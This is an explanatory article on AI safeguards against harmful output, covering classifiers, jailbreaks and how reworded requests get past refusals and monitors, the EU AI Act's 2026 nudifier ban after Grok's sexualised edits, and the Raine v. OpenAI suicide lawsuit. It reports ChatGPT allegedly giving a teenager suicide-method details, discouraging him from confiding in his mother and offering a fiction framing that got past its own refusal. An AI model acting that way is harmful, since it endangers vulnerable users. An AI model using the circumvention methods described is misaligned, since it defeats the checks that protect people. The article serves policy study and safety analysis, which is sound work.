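# Harmful output from AI models and the legal demand that safeguards resist manipulation

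## What models are expected to refuse and how refusals fail

Generative AI models produce text, images and computer code at a user's request, and their developers build them to refuse some requests. Harmful content is output that a law, a regulator or the developer prohibits. A model refuses a request when its training leads it to decline or when a filter blocks its answer. A safeguard is any measure that prevents harmful output or limits its use.

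Many governments want models to refuse certain requests, and since 2025 some have also wanted models to keep refusing when users try to get around the refusal. Engineers find the second goal much harder to achieve, because a model that refuses a plain request will often answer it when it is reworded. Legislators have trouble putting that goal into law, partly because "harmful" covers things that have little in common.

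### Three kinds of harmful output

Some output is illegal in itself, most plainly child sexual abuse material. European Union law now treats intimate images of real people who did not consent to them in a similar way. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, a prohibition that applies from 2 December 2026 forbids anyone to market, put into service or use an AI system that generates either. The requester's identity and purpose hardly matter, apart from some defences under national law. A filter can detect such images largely from their contents, although an image doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

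Other output harms the person in the conversation, as when a chatbot encourages a user's plan for suicide or reinforces a delusion. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which developers design to keep a user company. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including by referring users to crisis services, as the National Law Review explains. Texas prohibits the use of AI to encourage self-harm or violence, the ABA Journal reports, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve states with companion-chatbot laws by the middle of 2026. A refusal alone does not satisfy a crisis protocol, since the operator has to recognise that the user is in trouble and point to help. The signs may be spread across many messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document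 for a model the company released in September, describes test conversations in which the user's intent is typically clear only from the whole exchange.

Models are also expected to refuse to give information that helps someone harm other people, such as instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack, but much of this information has honest uses. In a guide to the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It intends to block ransomware and other malicious software. It also blocks the development of exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), although security professionals routinely write them to test a client's defences. It allows many requests to find flaws that other models can already find, and it does not intend to block debugging or patching. Testers differ from criminals in who they are and whose permission they have,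 and the text of a request seldom shows either.

The harm also depends on what people can get elsewhere. Anthropic gives the example of a model that users trick into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been a severe failure in December 2021, when no tool could find the flaw, but today it would score zero on the company's severity scale because every scanner detects it.

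### How a request passes through a deployed system

Developers layer several safeguards because each one fails on its own. They call this defence in depth. The Astra system card describes OpenAI's version in unusual detail, and its safeguards apply to a request in roughly the following order.

The first safeguards apply at the account level. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it rates as higher risk and to users it believes are under 18, and looser limits to security researchers and life-science organisations it has vetted. These checks miss people who have not yet given cause for suspicion and criminals who have taken over a vetted researcher's login. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool because it can also affect people doing legitimate defensive work.

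Next, a classifier, which is a smaller model, screens requests or answers and blocks those it rates as harmful. OpenAI runs two in sequence. A fast one checks only whether the topic falls under biological and chemical risk or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower one compares the main model's response with a detailed policy and blocks it if it is high-risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, warns that language models used as classifiers can miss harm that a user splits across innocent-looking requests or multiple accounts.

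The main model has its own refusal training. The developer shows it examples of requests to decline, then rewards the responses that human raters prefer, or that another AI model prefers when it applies written principles. The Frontier Model Forum says that current methods modify surface behaviour without altering the underlying capability. The knowledge stays in the model, and a phrasing unlike the training examples may bring it out. (With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, a user can train the refusals away altogether.)

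While the model is writing, OpenAI's activation classifiers check the numbers that the network computes to produce each word. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system holds back the text until a separate check determines whether to block it. These classifiers take little compute, but developers have to retrain them for every new model, and they may fail on cases more complex than those in their training. Anthropic sends flagged Fable 5 requests to a less capable model, so users can still get a response. At launch, this happened in under 5% of sessions on average.

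Monitoring continues after the user has received an answer. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may go to automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer, after which OpenAI may suspend or ban them. Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases better than filters do, but they are slow, have to read private conversations, and act only after the user has the answer. OpenAI accepts that some harmful answers about biological weapons will get through because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so refusals, blocks and bans can together hinder an attacker who has already obtained one answer. That reasoning does not apply to the other kinds of harm, because one abusive image is already a complete offence and one message may be enough to hurt a suicidal user.

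### Jailbreaks and how testers count them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, while a narrow jailbreak works for one or a few. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds the minor jailbreak, which reaches only material that the classifiers block as a precaution and that is very unlikely to do harm. People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. When a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, Anthropic replied that it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

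In red-teaming, people or programs try to defeat a model's safeguards so that the developer can fix the faults. This tests adversarial robustness, which is how well the safeguards withstand deliberate attacks. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful output sought. Anthropic reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers, trained using a written list of permitted and forbidden content, cut that rate from 86% to 4.4%.

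An attack's success rate means little without the number of tries. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). OpenAI therefore also reports a stricter measure, under which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attacks.

### Why a change of wording works

Suppose a bookshop trains its chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel, using thousands of requests like "Who is the murderer?" and "How does it end?", each paired with a polite refusal. The chatbot refuses a customer who asks for the murderer's name. But when another customer asks which character would be in prison in a sequel, it names the colonel. It has learned how requests for spoilers are usually worded, which only roughly predicts whether an answer would spoil the book. A filter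 trained on similar examples would also let the sequel question through. Either system might also mistakenly block a harmless request for a manual on car spoilers.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how wording affects refusals, using 647 harmful requests. Each request had a blunt, a direct and an indirect version, and both AI judges and human annotators confirmed that the intent stayed the same. Karne put every version to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, eight times, and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Two independent graders judged the answers against the original request. For 86% of the requests that the model refused when blunt but answered when softer, both graders found at least one answer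 harmful.

Filters had the same weakness. Karne set each of four published text classifiers to flag 1% of a pool of harmless prompts, then counted how many of those 344 softened requests got past. The best let through 153 and the worst 321. With the same 1% limit on false alarms, all seven monitors in the study combined missed 184, more than the best one missed alone. This is a problem for defence in depth, which works best when the layers fail on different requests.

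The result is limited because the text classifiers in the study checked only the request. There is good reason to have a classifier that checks the answer, since it examines the harmful text itself, however gently the user asked. Karne also found that training could fix much of the problem. After training on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, one filter caught 89% of the requests that the model answered, up from 24%.

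A false refusal occurs when a model refuses a harmless request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces false refusals to the harmless parts of harmful training examples, such as an everyday event or a phrase asking for help. Models learn these as cues for refusal along with the dangerous parts. When the researchers reworded the cues to look less like the training examples, models refused them less often.

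Developers also cause some false refusals on purpose. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, so that harmful ones are less likely to get through, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It later adjusted the biology filter to block far fewer harmless questions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) likewise warned that extra checks could interrupt legitimate work, including some with no apparent link to cybersecurity. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found this tradeoff when it tested Astra. The model refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

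### From DAN to layered defences

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users soon found that adding a block of text to a prompt could defeat its refusals. The best-known example, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, worked on almost any forbidden subject, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. Developers responded with classifiers, red-teaming and payments to outsiders who reported faults, and government institutes in Britain and the United States began testing models before release. One universal jailbreak defeated Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers in a public contest. Their successor did better in the tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), where no attack in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming drew answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. In February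 the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated way of finding jailbreaks, and in April the institute found a universal one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with its enlarged safety margin, and in September OpenAI released Astra with stronger refusal training in addition to its classifiers and account controls.

### Three meanings of robustness

Laws use "robustness" and similar terms for three different properties. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) separates two of them in Article 15 of the Act, which covers high-risk systems such as those that assess creditworthiness. Article 15(4) concerns steady performance under errors, faults and unusual inputs. For example, a hospital's diagnostic model may perform poorly on images from a new X-ray machine, even though nobody has attacked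 it. Article 15(5) concerns security against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses, for example by corrupting its training data.

The remaining property is refusal that survives manipulation, which is what governments mean when they demand that safeguards resist jailbreaks. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness in the Act's sense. The cybersecurity category is an imperfect match because Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised third parties", while the person who jailbreaks a chatbot is often an ordinary customer with a valid account. Reasonably foreseeable misuse, another EU concept, comes closer to describing what that customer does. It means use that the provider did not intend but could have expected from ordinary human behaviour.

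The Act also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues attribute this difference to the provider's weaker control over what attackers do. They add that nobody can guarantee complete protection, and that whether protection is legally adequate depends on the state of the art, meaning the best generally available practice at the time. Developers take a similar view of jailbreaks. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to them, and OpenAI aims for safeguards that would take an attacker considerable time and effort to defeat.

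## Grok's sexualised images and the EU ban that followed

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025 xAI opened Grok's image editing to X users, and many asked it to undress people in photographs. Köver (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an explainer for the German outlet netzpolitik.org, that users made countless sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images) of people who had not consented, including children. Small websites had sold the same service for years, but in Köver's view none drew as much public attention as Grok.

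Most of these users did not need a jailbreak, because Grok carried out plain requests. In January 2026, xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Once Grok was supposed to refuse such requests, the issue became how well its refusals would withstand jailbreaks.

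Governments acted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, then restored access after X promised further safeguards. California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI and demanded that it stop producing such images. The European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how platforms handle illegal content. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, arguing for a new ban, pointed out that this law deals mainly with how images spread on a platform and much less with the system that makes them.

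Britain had a similar gap. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers services where users share content with each other, search services and publishers of pornography. The Act clearly covers X but may not cover a chatbot that only talks to one user at a time, and Ofcom said it could not investigate the images people made on xAI's separate Grok service. *European Digital Compliance*, a digest by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists restrictions on AI chatbots among the measures since proposed in Britain. Britain also has new criminal offences aimed at tools that generate intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on applying them.

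### How the ban entered the AI Act

On 19 November 2025, before the Grok episode, the Commission had already proposed a bill to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its obligations. Members of the European Parliament pressed for a ban on "nudifiers", systems that turn an ordinary photograph into a nude one, and Parliament and the member states' governments added the ban to the bill.

Parliament's first version of the ban contained a broad exemption for systems with "effective safety measures" that stop users from creating such images, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament's press release on its negotiating position. On a strict reading, one successful jailbreak would show that the measures were not effective. The final text has a longer and more forgiving test, based on whether safeguards were reasonable and adequate.

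Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* records. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the bill, said that Parliament had "secured an outright ban on AI nudification apps". That fairly describes the rule for apps whose purpose is to undress people without their consent, but a provider can keep selling a general image generator that can make such images if its safeguards are good enough. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and gave companies until 2 December to adapt their systems.

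### What the ban covers

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added two practices to those prohibited by Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant and the child need not be identifiable or real.

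The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles, narrow point (ba) considerably. They define intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, bare buttocks and bare female breasts. The ban doesn't apply to a realistic picture of a partly undressed person if those parts stay covered. An edit that puts a stranger in a bikini may therefore be lawful under the AI Act, although xAI's own January restrictions applied to it. The ban also excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies. It still applies to a realistic body in an absurd setting, because only the person has to be realistic.

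The ban also doesn't cover removing religious clothing. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes tests by the Guardian in which chatbots from OpenAI, Google and xAI often removed hijabs from simulated portraits but refused some requests to remove dresses. A woman who wears a hijab may feel that such a picture exposes her body, but hair is not an intimate part under the regulation.

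Paragraph 1b exempts edits to an existing intimate picture that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. Brightening the picture or replacing its background is therefore allowed, but making a topless photograph fully nude is not.

The ban on use is narrower than the ban on supply. It applies only to a deployer who uses a system in order to make the prohibited material, so someone who produces such an image by accident does not break it. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph would usually be dealt with under criminal law instead, and recital 15 does not rule out such prosecutions.

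### The test for providers

Paragraph 1a sets out when a provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, breaks the ban. One way is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to generate the prohibited material. The AI Act defines intended purpose partly through the provider's instructions and advertising, so a company that promotes its product as a way to undress women will find it hard to argue that the product has a different purpose.

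A system with an innocent purpose is prohibited only if it meets three conditions together:

- Its design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make the prohibited material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Users can reach that outcome without "significant technical modification" of the system.
- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the outcome and correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

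After Grok, few companies that let users edit photographs of people could say they did not foresee requests to undress those people. The requirement that an outcome be "reproducible" limits the rule more. The rule would cover an outcome that the same prompt produces for one user after another, but not a strange result that nobody can obtain again. The regulation sets no number of successes or success rate at which an outcome becomes reproducible.

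The condition about modification separates people who use a system from people who rebuild it. Rewording a request or uploading a different photograph modifies nothing, while retraining the model on thousands of explicit pictures modifies it a great deal. Cases in between are harder, such as when a user adds a small ready-made file that somebody else trained. Adding the file takes a minute but changes how the model behaves, and the text does not specify whether the user's effort or the trainer's counts.

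The condition about safeguards requires a provider both to prevent misuse and to correct it. A company with excellent filters would fail the condition if it had no way of responding to reports, as would a company that answered every report within the hour but whose system produced undressed images of anyone on request.

### When safeguards are adequate

In Recital 12, the European Union's lawmakers give examples of safeguards, none of them compulsory. They include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, limiting usage, detecting abusive accounts, and having a procedure for reporting and removing content. A company that runs its model behind a website can use all of them, but one that publishes its model for download loses control of most of them once users have the file.

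Preventive measures must be reasonable for the particular system. According to the recital, they count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited material. The word "and" makes both conditions necessary, so a provider can't defend a filter that users constantly defeat by pointing out that its competitors use the same one. On a literal reading, a filter that works is also inadequate if the industry now uses something better.

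The assessment explicitly covers circumvention by users. The provider has to take account of misuse it knows about or could reasonably foresee, including foreseeable ways around its safeguards that need no significant technical modification. Most jailbreaks fit that description, and given Karne's results on softened requests, any provider should expect users to try rewording.

The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital also accepts those that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Suppose an image service receives two million attempts a month to undress someone and stops 99.9% of them. Its lawyers could call that a sufficient reduction, but the service would still produce 2,000 images a month, each of which harms a person, and a prosecutor could doubt that its safeguards are reliable. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its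 articles, so a provider that relies on the recital's weaker wording takes a risk.

Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked or in a sexual act, but that users can get around these blocks. If even the best available safeguards can be bypassed, a court has to decide how often they may fail and still count as adequate. A filter on finished pictures can detect nudity but not whether the person shown consented, so the safest setting is to block every realistic nude, including lawful ones.

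The duty to correct misuse is harder to meet when repairs don't last. In June 2026 InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) reported on tests by Mindgard, a British AI security company, which had found a way to make ChatGPT produce sexualised and violent images that OpenAI's rules forbid. OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC published the story, but Mindgard then said it had found other ways around them. The images may well have been outside the later ban, since the report does not say that they showed identifiable people's intimate parts, but any provider under the ban can expect the same sequence. Recital 12 requires "adequate corrective measures" after a circumvention, if they are reasonable. It does not set a deadline or specify how many failed repairs show that the original safeguards were inadequate.

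### Three invented systems

A hypothetical app called Peel turns photographs of clothed people into nudes. If its advertisements invite customers to try it on their colleagues, its purpose is to make images without consent, and its provider may not sell it in the EU, whatever filters it adds. If the provider instead says Peel is for couples who have both agreed, it can argue that the ban doesn't apply, because point (ba) covers only images made without consent. Under Recital 12, the safeguards for a system meant to make intimate images of real people should include a reliable way to collect consent and to demonstrate it afterwards. A box that the uploader ticks records only the uploader's claim that the person in the picture consented, and that person may not even know the picture exists.

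Palette is a general image editor with millions of users, most of whom retouch holiday photographs. It refuses a direct request for a nude but produces one when the request is worded less directly, and the same wording works for other users. Although Palette's purpose is innocent, the result is foreseeable and reproducible, and nobody has modified the system. Whether Palette is prohibited therefore depends on its safeguards. If it checks only the user's words, while competing services also check the finished picture, it probably falls short of the state of the art and is prohibited until its provider fixes it. If it checks both, and testers obtain a nude only once in many thousands of attempts, the provider has a respectable defence. That defence would weaken if the provider learned of a method that worked and did nothing about it.

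Köver adds that, for general systems such as Palette, the ban applies to the part that generates the prohibited content. The provider might therefore be able to switch off edits to photographs of people and keep selling the rest.

Fresco is a general model that refuses such requests however a user words them. Its developer publishes it for download, and someone retrains it on explicit images until it no longer refuses. Retraining on that scale looks like significant technical modification, so the original developer would probably not have broken the ban. Köver explains that the person who deliberately removes the safeguards is responsible for the altered version as a new system. If that person offers it to others, it is effectively another Peel. The original developer can improve the next version but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. It still has some duties after a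 report of misuse, but recital 12 lets authorities consider how the model was released when they decide what correction is reasonable.

### The dispute over jailbreaks and procedure

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, wanted a ban and was concerned about who would be liable when safeguards failed. Its April policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), argued that nobody can guarantee that users will never get around a safeguard, and that providers with adequate safeguards should not be liable when somebody does. It proposed exempting systems "that can only be bypassed with considerable effort". If a third party removes the safeguards, the brief would hold that party responsible and apply Article 5 to the system it has created.

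The final law follows much of this, tying the prohibition on general systems to missing safeguards and requiring explicit consent. But AlgorithmWatch's test was how much effort a bypass takes, whereas the regulation's test is whether it involves significant technical modification. An expert might need three weeks to find wording that defeats a filter. That takes considerable effort but no technical modification, so under the regulation the provider must argue that the method was not reasonably foreseeable, or that its safeguards were adequate despite it. Once the expert posts the wording online, other people can repeat the attack in seconds and the provider can hardly call it unforeseeable.

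This seems to me a better division than effort alone would give.

Discovering a jailbreak may take someone weeks, but most of the harm comes from people who copy it. A provider that monitors for jailbreaks can respond before many people have copied one.

In June, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, published *The AI Omnibus* (2026) with Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others. The joint paper urged Parliament to reject the whole bill. The groups accepted that the harm was real and severe, but feared that vague ideas of intimacy and sexual content would lead companies to filter too much. This would harm sex workers and restrict sexual health information, consensual adult expression and security testing. They also insisted that a provider should not be liable merely because someone can jailbreak a general-purpose system.

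The final text largely addresses their last point, since a successful jailbreak alone does not put a provider in breach. Their fear of over-filtering is harder to answer, because a provider that lets prohibited images through risks a large fine, while the new provisions contain no penalty for refusing a lawful picture. Recital 14 defends the ban as closely tailored and points to the limits on what it covers, but those limits restrain the authorities, and a company can still choose to block all nudity.

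EDRi also objected to the procedure. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission reviews the list of prohibited practices every year. The groups argued that a new prohibition should have come through that review, with public consultation and a proper assessment of alternatives, and that lawmakers had instead rushed it into a bill meant for technical simplification. They suspected that a popular ban was making a deregulatory package look protective. That suspicion has some basis, because the same law postpones many obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. But a review under Article 112 would have had to lead to a separate legislative proposal, and people were already using these systems to abuse others. The haste shows mainly in the terms the text leaves undefined, including "reproducible", "significant" and "sufficiently".

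### The first days of enforcement

The European Commission's announcement of 2 December, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, gives the maximum penalty as €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the same day, the Commission published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, with comments open until 8 January 2027, so providers had to comply before the guidance was final.

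National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office. In Germany, the responsible authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which according to Köver has received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act. The AI Office is solely responsible for many systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. Grok appears to fit that description. A national authority would usually handle an anonymous nudifier site built on someone else's model.

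The Commission first acted under the Digital Services Act rather than the new ban, sending requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. App stores are often the main way people get these apps. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) describes an October investigation in which test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 apps capable of undressing people in photographs or putting them into explicit videos. The apps had 5.5 billion downloads in total, a number so large that many of the users probably wanted an ordinary photo editor. When Apple and Google removed apps from their stores, the copies already on the test phones kept working.

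Nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were also still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, an investigation by Mantzarlis (2026) for the publication Indicator. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main concession to the law seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings in which users confirm that they have consent.

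Indicator also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a woman or man who does not exist, so that the test would not violate anyone.

No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress the person in it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This is good evidence that the sites do not refuse nudity, but weaker evidence about whether they check for consent, because the person was invented and could not consent. A site could claim that it would have blocked a photograph of a real person. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full insight into how these sites process uploads or a legally protected way to test them with real photographs that people have donated for the purpose.

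### Testing for material that is illegal to make

Adults can donate their photographs for testing, but this is not possible for child sexual abuse material. A red-teamer who gets past the safeguards may commit a crime, because producing or possessing such an image is an offence whatever the tester's motive. A careful developer can therefore face a conflict between the AI Act, which requires safeguards that demonstrably work, and criminal law, which forbids the most direct way to show that they do.

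Developers can test indirectly by searching the training data for known abuse images, checking that a model refuses written requests, or drawing inferences from how it handles adult nudity. Each method leaves a gap. A model that refuses one wording may accept another, and a model that has seen clothed children and naked adults may be able to combine them even if its training data contained no abuse images. If testers must stop before an image appears, they also cannot report an attack success rate.

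The EU law leaves the solution to its member states. Point (bb) does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence, which the European Audiovisual Observatory says states may offer for conduct with a medical, scientific or similar purpose. Recital 13 says the defence can cover red-teaming to assess whether a system complies with the ban, but it does not oblige any state to create the defence. The same test could therefore be lawful in one member state and a crime in another, so a company with staff in both would need to know where each tester was working.

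Even where the defence exists, it may not reassure testers. They would raise it only after the police had found the images, and they may not want to risk a judge deciding that their work was not scientific. Large developers can take legal advice and agree procedures with the authorities. Journalists and small research groups, who often find faults that companies miss, are less able to do so.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child abuse material. It also covered testing for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Authorised testers would know in advance that their work was lawful, and could examine a model before its release instead of waiting for abusive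 images to appear online.

Under authorisation, the government decides who may test, and testers without permission can still be prosecuted. The public therefore depends on the chosen organisations to be thorough and to report what they find. This restriction is probably justified for child abuse material, because an open exemption for "research" would give an excuse to people who want the images. But outsiders will find it harder to check a provider's claims about this material than about almost any other harmful content.

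## Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, and who answers when a user gets around the safeguards

EU lawmakers wrote their test for image generators into a statute, but in the United States, judges and juries may have to work out a similar test for chatbots from lawsuits over individual deaths. The issue arises most directly in *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a 16-year-old blame ChatGPT for his suicide and OpenAI replies that he got around its safeguards.

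### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that Adam came to treat ChatGPT as his closest confidant, told it about several suicide attempts and received detailed information about methods. They also allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to draft a farewell note. The lawyers chose these passages from thousands of chats. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI says the selections need more context and has given the court the full transcripts under seal.

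According to the lawyers, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week by April, but OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation. Tyson & Mendes, a law firm that has analysed the complaint, says perhaps the most startling allegation is that OpenAI could detect such a crisis and intervene but did not. The last photograph Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk. Anyone who had read the earlier messages would have understood the photograph, so the score suggests that the software assessed it without them.

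The family traces ChatGPT's behaviour to changes in OpenAI's written instructions for its models. Until May 2024, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content outright. Five days before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced the refusal with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". The lawyers call these instructions contradictory because the model had to keep talking about self-harm without encouraging it. That goes too far, since crisis counsellors do both every day. But counsellors also know which questions not to answer, whereas OpenAI, according to the lawyers, had told the model to assume users' best intentions and not to ask them to clarify their intent.

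The suit makes seven claims. In four of them, the family argues that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn people about its dangers, making each argument under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are a claim under California's unfair competition law, the parents' wrongful death claim, and a survival action, which pursues the claims Adam could have brought himself. The family wants damages and changes to ChatGPT, including mandatory age checks, parental consent and controls for minors, and the automatic ending of conversations about suicide or self-harm methods (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

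### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

In its answer, filed in November 2025 and quoted by Futurism, OpenAI argued that Adam's death, to the extent that anything "caused" it, resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI accuses him of breaking its rules that minors need a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, that nobody may use it for suicide or self-harm, and that nobody may bypass its safety measures.

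The company also argued that its safeguards had worked. Its lawyers said that ChatGPT pointed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, but that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. OpenAI also cited a help page that advises users to check ChatGPT's answers independently, Storyboard18 reported. That advice does little for someone in a suicidal crisis, because an accurate answer about methods is more dangerous to them than a wrong one.

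Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing". He said that OpenAI was trying to find fault with everyone else, and that it blamed even Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had designed it to work.

No jury has considered these arguments yet. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen Murphy in February, placed *Raine* and eleven other suits over ChatGPT under joint management and paused all twelve until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported joint management, while Matthew Raine and the plaintiff in one other case opposed it. The new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, filed four more suits in October and expects them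 to join the proceeding.

### How product liability law treats misuse

Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care. Under either rule, misuse by the customer does not by itself excuse the manufacturer.

For example, the maker of a kitchen chair intends people to sit on it but knows that some will stand on it to change a light bulb. If the legs snap under an ordinary adult who does this, the maker cannot escape liability by arguing that chairs are for sitting. It would have a much better defence if the customer had ridden the chair down a ski slope. California's standard jury instructions make a similar distinction, treating misuse as a complete defence only if it was so "highly extraordinary" that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. This is close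 to the concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse in EU law.

California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines rely on this test. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer alternative was feasible, what it would have cost, and whether it would have made the product worse in other ways.

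For a chatbot, the alternative design is usually another safeguard. The parents of Zane Shamblin, in one of the other coordinated cases, say OpenAI could have built in real refusals, ended conversations about self-harm and connected users to crisis help. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they allege that ChatGPT instead displayed a message about handing the conversation to a human but kept writing the replies itself.

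The Raines' lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for the full text of copyrighted books. This shows that OpenAI could train a model to refuse a category of request, but copyright refusals fail when users reword the request. Ending the conversation abruptly may also make a suicidal teenager feel rejected, a risk that doesn't arise when someone is refused a free book. It would be better for the chatbot to keep offering support while refusing information about methods, whatever reason the user gives. Novelists would lose some technical detail, but they can write a convincing scene without it.

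### Testing the circumvention defence

OpenAI's weakest argument rests on its terms of use. In California, a seller generally cannot use contract terms to avoid strict liability for physical injuries, and a minor can usually cancel a contract. The parents are also bringing their own claim for wrongful death, and they did not agree to the terms Adam accepted. The rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm may even help the family, because it is evidence that OpenAI expected some users to try.

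The evidence that ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times could also support either side. It shows that a safeguard was operating, and a jury might conclude that OpenAI had made a serious effort. But it also suggests that ChatGPT detected danger each time and continued the conversation anyway.

OpenAI claims that Adam disguised his intentions, which bears on what the safeguards could have detected. According to the complaint, Adam asked ChatGPT about suicide methods in March 2025, and it offered, unprompted, to help if the question was for a piece of writing. It resisted his next question and gave him crisis resources. When Adam then said he was working on a character, ChatGPT answered.

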